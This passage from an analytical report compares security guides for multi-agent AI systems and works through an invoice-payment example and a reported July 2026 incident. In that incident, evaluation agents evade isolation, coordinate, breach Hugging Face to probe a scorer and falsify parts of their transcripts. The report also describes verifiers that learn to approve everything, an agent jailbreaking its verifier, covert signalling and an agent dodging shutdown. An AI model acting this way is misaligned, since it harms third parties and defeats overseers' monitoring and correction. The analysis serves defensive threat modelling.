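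Ordinary software can provide a check that doesn't share the model's weaknesses. Planted syntax errors had little effect on Self-collaboration, which runs its code through an outside compiler. For invoices, a program could compare the reader's total with the sum of the line items in the supplier's electronic file, if the supplier sends one. The program would need to take the line items directly from the file, because comparing two numbers the reader extracted would repeat the reader's mistake.

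Someone or something must also act on a check's result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checks at the boundaries between components must give information about the consequences to someone who can act on it. If the invoice system required the verifier's signed approval record before any payment, the verifier's objections would block payment whether or not the payer read them.

### Limits on approvals

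Human review can also be weaker than it looks. In the example of the 1,000 invoices, the verifier with no blind spot catches 40 of the 50 errors. Suppose it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 950 correctly read invoices. A person then receives about 88 alerts, 40 of them real. If that person examines 50 alerts carefully and approves the other 38 without reading them, about 17 real errors get through. Together with the 10 that the verifier missed, 27 errors pass. The overloaded reviewer does almost as much harm as the shared blind spot, even though the verifier flagged most of these errors.

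OWASP recommends limiting the number of requests, automating low-risk approvals, spreading the work across reviewers and using trust scores to put the riskiest cases first. It gives no evidence of how well these measures work. A limit also needs a rule for what happens when the system reaches it. If the company caps alerts at 50 and lets the other payments proceed, the cap leads to the same 27 errors as the careless approvals. The remaining payments should wait until someone has time to review them, so some suppliers will be paid late.

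Trust scores can also put the wrong cases first. If the score reflects how confident the agents are, an error that the reader and verifier share will receive a high score and go to the back of the queue. The company could reserve a few of the 50 places for payments chosen at random, including ones that no agent has flagged. This would catch only a few errors, but the company could use the sample to estimate how many its agents are missing.

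## Rogue agents and collusion

The company can check a random sample of payments to measure how many errors its verifier misses, but not why it misses them. The verifier may be misreading invoices by mistake. It may also be a rogue agent, which acts outside its assigned purpose, or it may be colluding with the payer against the company's interest.

### Three causes with different remedies

Guides often put three different situations under one name.

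- In a takeover, an outsider controls the agent. For example, an attacker rewrites the verifier's instructions so that it approves every invoice from one supplier. The company can close the way in and restore a clean copy. (Impersonation is different, because the real verifier still works correctly.)
- With a diverging objective, nobody has interfered, but the agent pursues something other than what the company intended. A clean copy would behave the same way, so the company has to change the objective or limit what the agent can do.
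- In a harmful combination, every agent behaves acceptably and the harm comes only from their joint effect. The three payments of $8,000 that together avoided the $10,000 limit are an example. The company has no faulty agent to replace and must change how the agents work together.

The main entries cover these causes unevenly.

| Entry | Takeover | Diverging objective | Harmful combination |
|---|---|---|---|
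| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | In one of its two descriptions | Yes | No |
| T13 Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | Yes | No | No |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Yes | Yes | Partly, through collusion |
| Emergent collusion, in the playbook for OWASP's multi-agent guide | No | No | Yes |
| Agent compromise, in Microsoft's taxonomy | Yes | No | No |
| Collusion, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's report | Not necessary | Not necessary | Yes |

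OWASP's summary table describes T7 as an agent developing harmful strategies without direct malicious input. The longer description says attackers can also cause this behaviour through prompt injection, but none of the five scenarios mentions an attacker. In one, a trading agent puts its profit targets above the law, and in another, an agent manipulates its own availability targets to avoid being shut down. T7 is therefore best read as the entry for diverging objectives. OWASP separates it from hallucination because the behaviour comes from reasoning towards a goal, not from a random error.

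OWASP limits T13 to malicious or compromised agents, although the title suggests an agent that goes wrong by itself. In one scenario, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent transaction through several agents with few privileges. Each approves a fragment, and the transaction avoids manual review. The approving agents may all behave acceptably, but the fraud starts with a hostile agent that the company could remove.

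ASI10 is broader because, according to TechRepublic, it covers both compromised and misaligned agents. *OWASP ASI10*, an explanation by the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes the entry as concerning how an agent behaves after it has diverged, whatever the cause. This suits an investigator who sees the behaviour before knowing its cause. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, since restoring a clean copy of the agent works after a takeover but not when the agent's objective is at fault.

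"Collusion" also has several meanings. The playbook uses the word for blockchain agents that crash a price without cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's definition requires cooperation, but each colluding agent may still serve its own company well, as the suppliers' pricing agents would. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt use "emergent collusion" for agents that reinforce each other's outputs for mutual gain. They say OWASP's multi-agent guide warns about a loss of trust between agents but not about agents cooperating to exploit a score.

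### Threats that need more than one agent

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose five classes of threat in which agents work together or turn on each other. They rate OWASP's coverage as partial for three of them (emergent collusion, insider threats and backdoors) and find no coverage of the other two.

An emergent insider threat is an agent that attacks another agent in its own system because their objectives conflict. For example, a payment agent rewarded for completed invoices might learn to jailbreak a verifier by adding wording that makes it skip its checks. Unlike in collusion, the verifier would be the victim, and its own objective might be sound. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt think such behaviour could also arise from what an agent learns within its current context, so it could appear without any retraining.

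Splitting a harmful task across different models is harder to classify. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt define this threat as one where each agent complies with the rules in isolation, but their example pairs a model that refuses harmful requests with a jailbroken one. The jailbroken model breaks its rules, so the example is partly a takeover. In a case that fitted the definition, an investigator who examined each agent separately would find no violation and could not say which agent was responsible.

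In emergent covert coordination, agents develop private signals that let them cooperate without a monitor noticing. Multi-agent backdoors are hidden behaviours in a model that let the agents built on it act together.

### When approving everything earns the most points

Suppose the company scores the payer and the verifier as a pair, giving them one point for each completed invoice and none for a rejected one. Each month the company tries several versions of both agents' instructions and keeps the pair with the highest score.

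In the same batch of 1,000 invoices, the reader misreads 50. A careful verifier rejects 40 of those and wrongly rejects about 48 of the 950 correct ones, so the pair completes about 912. If the verifier approves everything, the pair completes all 1,000 and gains about 88 points. Of these, 40 are for wrong payments that a careful verifier would have stopped, and the number of errors that pass rises from 10 to 50.

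Every month, versions of the verifier that reject less score higher, so the company gradually selects one that rejects nothing. The company also stops using versions of the payer that hold back doubtful payments, because they score lower than versions that send them. Neither agent has to propose anything to the other. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give almost the same example, in which a verifier always accepts an executor's output to keep the success rate high.

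The company could deduct p points for each wrong payment it discovers. If it discovers a share d of them, the careful verifier scores higher only when

p > 88 ÷ (40 × d)

A penalty of more than 2.2 points is enough if the company finds every wrong payment, but it has to exceed 22 points if the company finds one in ten. A company that rarely checks its payments would probably set the penalty too low, because it would not know how many errors it was missing.

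Nothing in the message log looks wrong. For each invoice, it records the planner's assignment, the payer's prepared payment, the verifier's approval and the bank's confirmation. A careful verifier would also have given about 912 of the 1,000 approvals, and the remaining 88 or so are worded the same way. Every entry has a valid signature, comes from an agent in its proper role and appears in the right order. No agent asks another to break a rule, so a filter for hostile instructions finds nothing. The circuit breaker that stops payments when rejections triple does not trip, because rejections have fallen to zero. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that message content cannot show whether agents reached their conclusions independently.

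The evidence is in the pattern across many invoices. A verifier that normally rejects 8.75% of invoices would approve 50 in a row only about 1% of the time (0.9125⁵⁰). But a verifier that rejected a few correct invoices at random could keep its usual rejection rate and still approve every wrong payment.

Planting wrong invoices is a better test. A verifier that catches 80% of wrong invoices would approve three planted ones in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The test works only if the agents cannot tell planted invoices from real ones. If they can, the company will select a verifier that checks the planted invoices carefully and approves all the others.

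Even a failed test does not prove collusion. Yang and colleagues note that strategic coordination can be hard to distinguish from common causes, such as a shared model or source. The company could repeat the monthly selection with a score that rewards correct decisions. If the agents started rejecting wrong invoices again, the old score was probably the cause. If they did not, they may all be missing the same errors.

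Adding verifiers and taking a vote would not solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues cite the classical rule that a group can guarantee a sound decision only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. Seven verifiers could therefore tolerate two faulty ones, but a score that rewards approval would affect all seven.

T7 and ASI10 both fit this case, and Aikido lists approval agents that silently approve unsafe actions as an example of ASI10. T13 and Microsoft's "agent compromise" entry do not fit, because no outsider has tampered with either agent, and a team relying on them would wrongly look for an intruder.

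### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face through the chain of steps across several organisations described earlier. The breach is the largest known test of these categories. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The figures for the breach's scale come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

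OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received tasks that originated with the coordinator.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers of Hugging Face's dataset server between 11 and 13 July. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

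The two reports give slightly different motives. METR found that many of the agents had been given unintentionally impossible tasks, and that these agents looked for a general way to pass. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, since the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop agents from investigating the scorer. The agents also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their results, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

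The main cause of the incident was a diverging objective, as the agents pursued a passing score by means that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The incident was not a takeover, because no outsider controlled the agents. It was also not a combination of agents that each behaved acceptably, because some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

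Cooperation still made the failure worse. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could inform the others. OpenAI reports that earlier, in May, one agent tried to reach the internet by itself and failed. Later that month, other agents succeeded, partly by using information they had shared. The circumstances differed, so the two attempts are not a controlled comparison, but they fit what Yang and colleagues call an amplified failure.

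Several entries match part of the incident.

- In OWASP's longer list, T7 matches the motive. T8 (untraceability) is also relevant, because METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. T13 matches the behaviour but not the cause.
- In the Top 10, ASI10 fits well, since it includes misaligned agents and concealment.
- In MAESTRO, the closest threats are agents that evade detection and misaligned goals that pass from one agent to another.
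- In Microsoft's taxonomy, agent compromise describes a similar danger but assumes an attacker.
- The Cooperative AI Foundation's collusion fits because the agents cooperated and harmed a third party.
- Of the classes that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose, emergent collusion fits the shared pursuit of a score. Emergent insider threats fit the attempts to defeat a check, although the agents' targets included an outside company.

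None of these entries covers agents forming a multi-agent system that OpenAI had not built. A team that applied OWASP's six questions to the evaluation as designed would have answered no to the question about interacting agents and skipped T12 to T14. Microsoft's agent injection covers an unexpected member, but only one that an attacker adds to an existing system. Yang and colleagues come closest because they treat membership as changeable during a run, but they list this as a condition that affects attacks, not as a threat. A threat model for supposedly separate agents should therefore include every service they share, since any of these might carry messages between them.

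The agents may have learned to communicate during training. OpenAI reports that agents began leaving each other notes during training runs in May, and the research model that drove most of the July attack trained while that channel was open. The timing makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it.

OpenAI also had chances to intervene. On 27 June, responders linked an alert to agents exchanging messages through a shared service, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents' objective had not changed, and by the next day they had found a new way to communicate. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Aikido recommends kill switches for ASI10, but a kill switch helps only if someone recognises in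 time that the agents must be stopped.

The counts are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied for much of the reading on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and did not have a small part of the communication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says these removals did not affect anything important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

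### What researchers have observed and what the guides anticipate

The evidence is much stronger for some of these threats than for others.

| Threat | Strongest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of an agent | Red-team attacks on deployed systems | Observed |
| Diverging objective | Replit's coding agent; the Hugging Face breach | Observed |
| Cooperation that nobody planned | The Hugging Face breach | Observed in an internal evaluation |
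| Collusion that researchers set up | A benchmark in which it succeeded in 3% to 13% of cases | Tested |
| Harmful task split into acceptable parts | Experiments that compared single fragments with the whole | Tested |
| Covert coordination | Laboratory studies | Tested |
| Multi-agent backdoors | Early studies | Mostly anticipated |
| Executor and verifier that drift together because of a shared score | A scenario | Anticipated |
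| Emergent insider threats | A scenario, with a partial parallel in the Hugging Face breach | Anticipated |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the Top 10's risks are not theoretical. For ASI10 they cite the Replit incident, which involved only one agent and so gives no evidence about collusion. The scenarios for T7 also vary in how well they are supported. OWASP writes that a military drone "reportedly" treated an order to abort as an obstacle, and says that work on the threat is at an early stage.

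The Hugging Face breach is better documented, but it happened under unusual conditions. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the evaluation ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe, but METR's investigation did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

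The best evidence for harmful combinations comes from experiments. Yang and colleagues single out *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks*, which isolated the effect of combining prompt fragments by testing them separately and then together. They also cite *Lying with Truths*, in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false belief. They found much less direct evidence that agents can permanently redirect one another's goals. Many studies measure a change in behaviour without stating which goal the system was supposed to protect.

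Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt published their classes eleven months before the breach. They correctly expected agents to cooperate in pursuit of a score and to attack the checks on their work. But their examples involve planners, executors and verifiers that a developer has deliberately connected, whereas the agents in July had to find each other.

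## Where the guides agree, where they differ and what they miss

Most threats to the invoice system have an entry in at least one guide, though often under different names. None of the guides has an entry for the unplanned group of agents in the Hugging Face breach.

### Six guides side by side

The table below compares six guides on fourteen kinds of threat from the earlier sections. A guide gets "full" if it has an entry for the threat that isn't limited to certain cases. It gets "partial" if its entry covers only some cases, such as those with an attacker, or if the threat appears only as an example under another heading. Otherwise it gets "none".

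The "full" grades follow the guides' own classifications. The "partial" grades are judgements based on the entries' titles and descriptions, and another reader could reasonably change some of them. Published mappings also cover parts of the comparison. OWASP maps the risks in AIVSS, its severity scheme, to the Top 10 and to MAESTRO's layers, and the playbook based on OWASP's multi-agent guide maps T1 to T15 to those layers.

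The MAESTRO column refers to the seven layers of the framework's first version. The Microsoft column includes the seven additions of 2026, and the ATLAS column includes the agent techniques MITRE has added since autumn 2025. The last column refers to the Cooperative AI Foundation's three failures of cooperation.

| Threat | OWASP's longer list | OWASP's Top 10 | MAESTRO | Microsoft | ATLAS | Cooperative AI report |
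|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity or altered messages | Full (T9, T12) | Full (ASI07) | Full | Partial | Partial | None |
| A genuine message or permission that an agent should not act on | Partial (T3, T14) | Partial (ASI03) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Poisoned memory or shared data | Full (T1) | Full (ASI06) | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Stale, confused or distorted context | None | None | None | Partial | None | None |
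| Tool misuse and unexpected code execution | Full (T2, T11) | Full (ASI02, ASI05) | Full | Partial | Full | None |
| Exhausted resources | Full (T4) | None | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Supply chain compromise | Full (T17) | Full (ASI04) | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Errors that spread | Partial (T5) | Full (ASI08) | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| Checks that share a blind spot or follow a bad score | None | None | Partial | None | None | None |
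| Overwhelmed or misled reviewers | Full (T10, T15) | Partial (ASI09) | Partial | Full | Partial | None |
| Missing or false records | Full (T8) | None | Full | Partial | None | None |
| An agent that an attacker controls | Full (T13) | Full (ASI10) | Full | Full | Partial | None |
| An agent with a diverging objective | Full (T7) | Full (ASI10) | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| Collusion and harmful combinations | None | Partial (ASI10) | Partial | Partial | None | Full |

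All five security guides have full entries for memory poisoning and supply chain compromise. Both threats closely resemble problems in ordinary software, where attackers also corrupt databases and tamper with updates. The guides share some contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

Three threats have no full entry in any of the guides: acting on a genuine message that should have been ignored, working from stale or confused context, and relying on checks that share a blind spot. In each case, every agent may be working as its developer intended, so there may be no attacker or broken part for an entry to describe. One example is the invoice system's verifier, which has no independent account number to check against.

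In the row on records, the result for OWASP depends on which of its lists is checked. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes an authorisation system for agents, found that repudiation and record tampering were missing from ATLAS, a Cisco taxonomy and OWASP's older list for LLM applications. However, OWASP's agentic list has covered untraceable actions under T8 since its first version.

The share of risks covered can also depend on which list is used. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a filter for agents' inputs and outputs, and compares its own set of risks with three OWASP lists. The set covers 80% of the LLM list, 60% of the Top 10 for agents and 47% of the longer agentic list. A vendor that claims to cover "most OWASP risks" could therefore be right or wrong depending on which list it means.

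Adding up the table's columns would have a similar problem, because the totals depend on how the threats are divided into rows. If code execution had its own row, ATLAS would gain another "full" and the Cooperative AI report another "none".

### One incident, several entries

The guides classify different things, so the number of entries for the same attack can differ between them. The hostile invoice is one event, but it would appear as several techniques in ATLAS and as none of the Cooperative AI Foundation's failures, because the agents cooperated well.

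Even within one guide, a single incident can have several labels. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026 and labelled them with the Top 10. They judged 451 to be within its scope. Those records have 964 labels, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 have more than one. At that rate, a company that counted labels instead of incidents would more than double its total.

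Kumar and colleagues list the minimum evidence needed for each label, which helps with some of the overlaps described earlier. Tool misuse (ASI02) applies only if the agent stayed within its privileges. Insecure communication (ASI07) applies only if someone interfered with a message in transit between agents. Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) applies only if a person took the harmful action after relying on the agent.

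By these rules, the hostile $8,000 invoice gets four labels if the false account number also reaches the memory and causes a second payment:

- ASI01, because text from an attacker redirected the agents' actions;
- ASI02, because the payer used a legitimate tool within its permissions;
- ASI06, because a corrupted entry in memory affected a later decision;
- ASI08, because the fault spread beyond the session where it began.

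ASI07 does not apply, because nobody altered a message and the rule for that label doesn't cover a legitimate verifier's mistaken approval. ASI09 does not apply either, because no person approved the payment.

*MCP-38* (2026), a list of 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, treats this kind of overlap as a defect. Its example is a "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after users have come to trust it. This threat falls under several of the Top 10's entries but matches none of them precisely, which the paper says makes the Top 10 less useful to engineers securing MCP. The complaint is fair when someone has to assign a fix to one team, but several labels are better for searching old incidents, because people can find the case under any of them.

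The registry meets both needs by storing the dominant label first, so a team can count incidents by that label and search by all of them. The team should be careful about ranking threats by the totals, which Kumar and colleagues advise against. Automatic rules supplied all the labels for 175 records, and the second reviewer could see the existing labels when checking them, so the study does not measure how often two people would independently agree. The researchers also work for a company that sells security for agents.

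### Whether accidents have a place

The registry provides some evidence of how much a guide misses by covering only threats that involve an attacker. In 92 of the 487 records, no adversary triggered the event, and 87 of those 92 events caused real harm. By contrast, only 2 of the 199 vulnerabilities that researchers or vendors disclosed responsibly had harmed anyone by the registry's definition. OWASP's Top 10 names EchoLeak, for example, as the incident for goal hijacking, but Kumar and colleagues count it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

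Excluding accidents that involved vehicles or other machines without a language model, the registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of the 81 that caused real harm, 34 (42%) had no adversary. This share can't be generalised to all agent failures because the registry contains only published incidents, and accidents that hurt nobody rarely make the news, whereas researchers often publish harmless attacks. Even so, a guide limited to attackers would not cover a large part of the documented harm.

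ATLAS is designed to cover attacks, not accidents, while OWASP's lists and Microsoft's taxonomy have some entries that fit accidents. Kumar and colleagues found at least one Top 10 label for every record within its scope, but their procedure aimed to leave no record unlabelled, so this isn't strong evidence that the Top 10 is complete.

Security tests can have the same limit. The registry study examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents that use tools, and found that every case starts with an attacker. A company could run the whole set on its invoice system without checking what happens when the reader misreads $1,000 as $7,000.

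### A score for sixteen frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), written in response to a NIST request for information, is the broadest attempt to measure the guides' coverage. It scores 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats. The 16 include OWASP's agentic work, ATLAS and ATFAA (the 2025 framework by Narajala and Narayan), but most are general guidance from government bodies. The paper does not score Microsoft's taxonomy or the Cooperative AI report.

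The work had five main steps.

1. The researchers compiled a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters.
2. They prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each component, connection and way of operating. The model had to explain why each threat differed from those already known for a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates.
3. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the candidates in a first round. The team then revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope.
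4. They planned a literature search for each candidate. These searches were still under way when the paper appeared.
5. They organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories, and each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on every item.

A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific countermeasure. The scale has no zero, so a framework that omits a threat gets the same score as one that barely covers it.

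OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. ATFAA and a toolkit from CDAO, the US Defense Department's digital and AI office, both reached 62.2%, and ATLAS reached 52.8%. A set of Defense Department guidelines had the lowest coverage, at 6.2%. The table shows which framework did best in each category.

| Category | Items | Highest-scoring framework | Its mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
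| Agents' use of tools | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO toolkit | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO toolkit and ATLAS | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO toolkit | 1.68 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) | 1.83 |
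| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 |

Averaged over all 16 frameworks, scores were lowest for non-determinism (agents behaving differently on the same input) at 1.231, data leakage at 1.340 and trust exploitation at 1.369. Memory poisoning had the highest average, at 1.578. Five items scored 1 in every framework.

### What the 65.3% means

Coverage here is the share of items on which a framework scored 2 or 3. A reader might suspect that it is the mean score divided by three, which would say nothing about how many threats OWASP covers. The published numbers rule this out. OWASP scored 3 on 28 items. If it scored at least 2 on 126 of the 193 (65.3%), then 98 items scored 2 and 67 scored 1, and the mean is

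(28 × 3 + 98 × 2 + 67 × 1) ÷ 193 = 347 ÷ 193 = 1.798

which is the mean that Nguyen and colleagues report. Dividing it by three would have given 59.9%. OWASP's documents therefore offer at least indirect help with about two-thirds of the list, but a direct countermeasure for only 14.5% of it.

The abstract's claim that "no reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category" therefore cannot be true. If OWASP covered half or less of every category, it could not cover 65.3% of the whole list. The table also contradicts the claim, because OWASP averaged 2.12 on the 16 memory items and so must have scored 2 or 3 on more than half of them. Even if all those scores were 3s, it would need nine of them to reach that average.

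The researchers were probably describing the frameworks as a group. Their chart of category averages sets 1.6 as the level at which most frameworks give meaningful coverage, and no category reaches it. That describes the field reasonably well, but it doesn't mean that each framework fails in every category.

Some of the rankings are also separated by only one point. On threats that arise while a system is running, the CDAO toolkit leads OWASP by 1.651 to 1.642, or 180 points to 179 over 109 items. ATLAS also leads OWASP by one point on workflow architecture. In either case, changing a single score by one point would produce a tie.

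### How far to trust the scores

The results depend heavily on the list of threats. The model had to explain what made each threat specific to multi-agent systems, and this requirement could produce such an explanation even for threats that aren't. For example, one of the detailed threats is a browser attack that captures keyboard shortcuts to approve an action, which would work just as well against someone supervising one agent.

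The five items that no framework covers are also less alarming than they first appear. Three concern the specialised planning methods Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of steps, and hierarchical task networks, which break a goal down using stored recipes. The fourth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a leftover category, for which a guide can hardly offer a direct countermeasure. The fifth is the exploitation of resource limits, and OWASP's score of 1 for it is debatable because T4 covers resource overload.

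Each item counts equally, so categories with more items carry more weight. Non-determinism has 34 items, while injection has seven, or 3.6% of the total. A framework could therefore be excellent on injection and gain almost nothing in the ranking, even though Microsoft's red team found indirect prompt injection to be its most reliable way into real agent systems.

The scale also gives points for countermeasures rather than for naming threats. That helps explain why a toolkit for responsible AI came second, and why ATLAS scored highest on trust exploitation even though it got only "partial" for misplaced trust in the comparison of six guides. ATLAS can earn a 2 for indirect coverage because it includes general impersonation techniques, even if it doesn't describe why one agent believes another.

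OWASP's score in the ranking combines five documents, including the Top 10 and MAESTRO, so a team cannot use it to choose between them. The ATLAS score is for an edition from spring 2025, which predates many of MITRE's techniques for agents.

The paper's method section and analysis do not identify who assigned the scores or report a second scorer. Two careful people would probably disagree often across the 3,088 scores (193 items for each of 16 frameworks), many of which are a choice between "minimal" and "indirect".

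Other researchers also measure existing work against their own categories. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), Cisco rates ATLAS, NIST and OWASP alongside its own framework. Cisco and NIST get "yes" for covering an AI system's whole life cycle, while ATLAS and OWASP get "partial". Yang and colleagues compare earlier reviews along the dimensions that organise their own, but warn against reading the result as a ranking of quality. Unlike Cisco, Nguyen and colleagues did not rate a framework of their own, but they still used their own list to decide what counted as coverage.

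The finding on non-determinism is more reliable than the exact ranking. Two of the 34 non-determinism items are among the odd ones on planning methods, but leaving them out raises the average only from 1.231 to about 1.245, still the lowest of the nine. The finding is also consistent with OWASP's two lists, neither of which has an entry for inconsistent decisions.

### The 17 gaps, a year later

Three documents have appeared since Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed their 17 classes in August 2025: the Top 10, version 1.1 of OWASP's longer list, and the draft of MAESTRO version 2.

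In the table below, "closed" means a later entry describes the threat, including how it arises between agents. "Narrowed" means an entry covers some cases or the resulting harm, but not the cause. "Open" means no later entry fits. The grades for the Top 10 rely on published summaries of its entries and on the registry's evidence rules, so details in the full entries could raise some of them.

| Proposed class | Verdict in 2025 | Closest later entry | State |
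|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning collapse | Not covered | ASI08, once a bad plan spreads | Narrowed |
| Metric overfitting | Not covered | ASI10, if chasing the score does harm | Narrowed |
| Unsafe delegation escalation | Not covered | ASI03, which includes inherited access | Closed |
| Evaluation framework failures | Not covered | None | Open |
| Delegation pressure | Not covered | None | Open |
| Affective prompt framing | Not covered | None; ASI09 concerns persuading people | Open |
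| Emergent covert coordination | Not covered | ASI10, which includes collusion but not hidden signals | Narrowed |
| Harmful task split across different models | Not covered | None | Open |
| Context distortion | Not covered | None | Open |
| Context confusion | Not covered | None | Open |
| Goal drift | Partly covered | None; ASI01 requires an attacker | Open |
| Hallucinated inference | Partly covered | ASI08 | Closed |
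| Emergent collusion | Partly covered | ASI10, as a form of rogue behaviour | Narrowed |
| Misreporting by a legitimate agent | Partly covered | ASI10, if the agent's deception does harm | Narrowed |
| Multi-agent backdoors | Partly covered | ASI04, for the tampered model | Narrowed |
| Emergent insider threats | Partly covered | ASI10, for the attacking agent | Narrowed |
| Social engineering of software maintainers | Partly covered | T17 and ASI04, for the harmful component | Narrowed |

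Two of the 17 classes are closed, eight are narrower and seven are open. T5 and T3 already described part of the two closed classes, so the Top 10's main change there was to remove the requirement for an attacker.

Nearly all the progress came from the Top 10. Of the two threats that version 1.1 added, only supply chain compromise relates to any of the proposed classes. The cross-cutting layers of MAESTRO version 2 are an obvious place for delegation escalation and covert coordination, but the draft doesn't describe what to look for, so it doesn't fully cover either class by itself.

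ASI10 accounts for five of the eight narrowed classes. It helps an investigator who sees an agent behaving badly, but it is so broad that it covers both agents exchanging secret signals and an agent inflating its results, which need different defences.

Several of the open classes involve influence between legitimate agents. The Top 10 gives a team no entry to start from when a planner overrules the verifier, an executor's confident tone wins approval, or a goal shifts with each handover. Context distortion is a different issue because a security measure causes it. A guide that lists threats and countermeasures separately has no natural place for such a failure.

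An open class isn't necessarily a serious omission. OWASP may have judged some of the 17 too speculative for a list of ten, and the evidence for several of them was thin in 2025.

### Whether the guides help a team find threats

Nguyen and colleagues scored the text of the guides, and Kumar and colleagues labelled past incidents. Neither study gave a guide to a team and counted the threats the team found. A guide with fewer entries might do better in practice if people read all of it.

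Some indirect evidence supports MAESTRO. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites work on NetMoniAI in which MAESTRO-style reasoning led to earlier detection. The improvement came from isolating memory, validating the planner's output and monitoring for anomalies. The survey notes that such evaluations are still specific to one system. They also test the controls, which a team might have chosen without MAESTRO.

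Researchers could run a direct test fairly cheaply by giving the description of the invoice system to several teams of similar experience, some with OWASP's six questions, some with MAESTRO's layers and some with only Shostack's four questions. The system has at least three weaknesses that the teams would not know about in advance: purchase orders without account numbers, a memory that the reader can overwrite, and an approval limit that an attacker can avoid by making three payments of $8,000. The researchers would count the weaknesses each team found, the false leads it followed and the hours it spent.

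The guides would probably differ in which problems they help a team find. OWASP's question about memory directs a team to the supplier records. Following each valuable asset, as the playbook instructs, should reveal the missing account number, though MAESTRO's list of layers alone might not. The split payments don't match any entry well, so finding them would depend more on the team. Several teams would therefore need to try each guide, because results might vary more between teams using the same guide than between guides.
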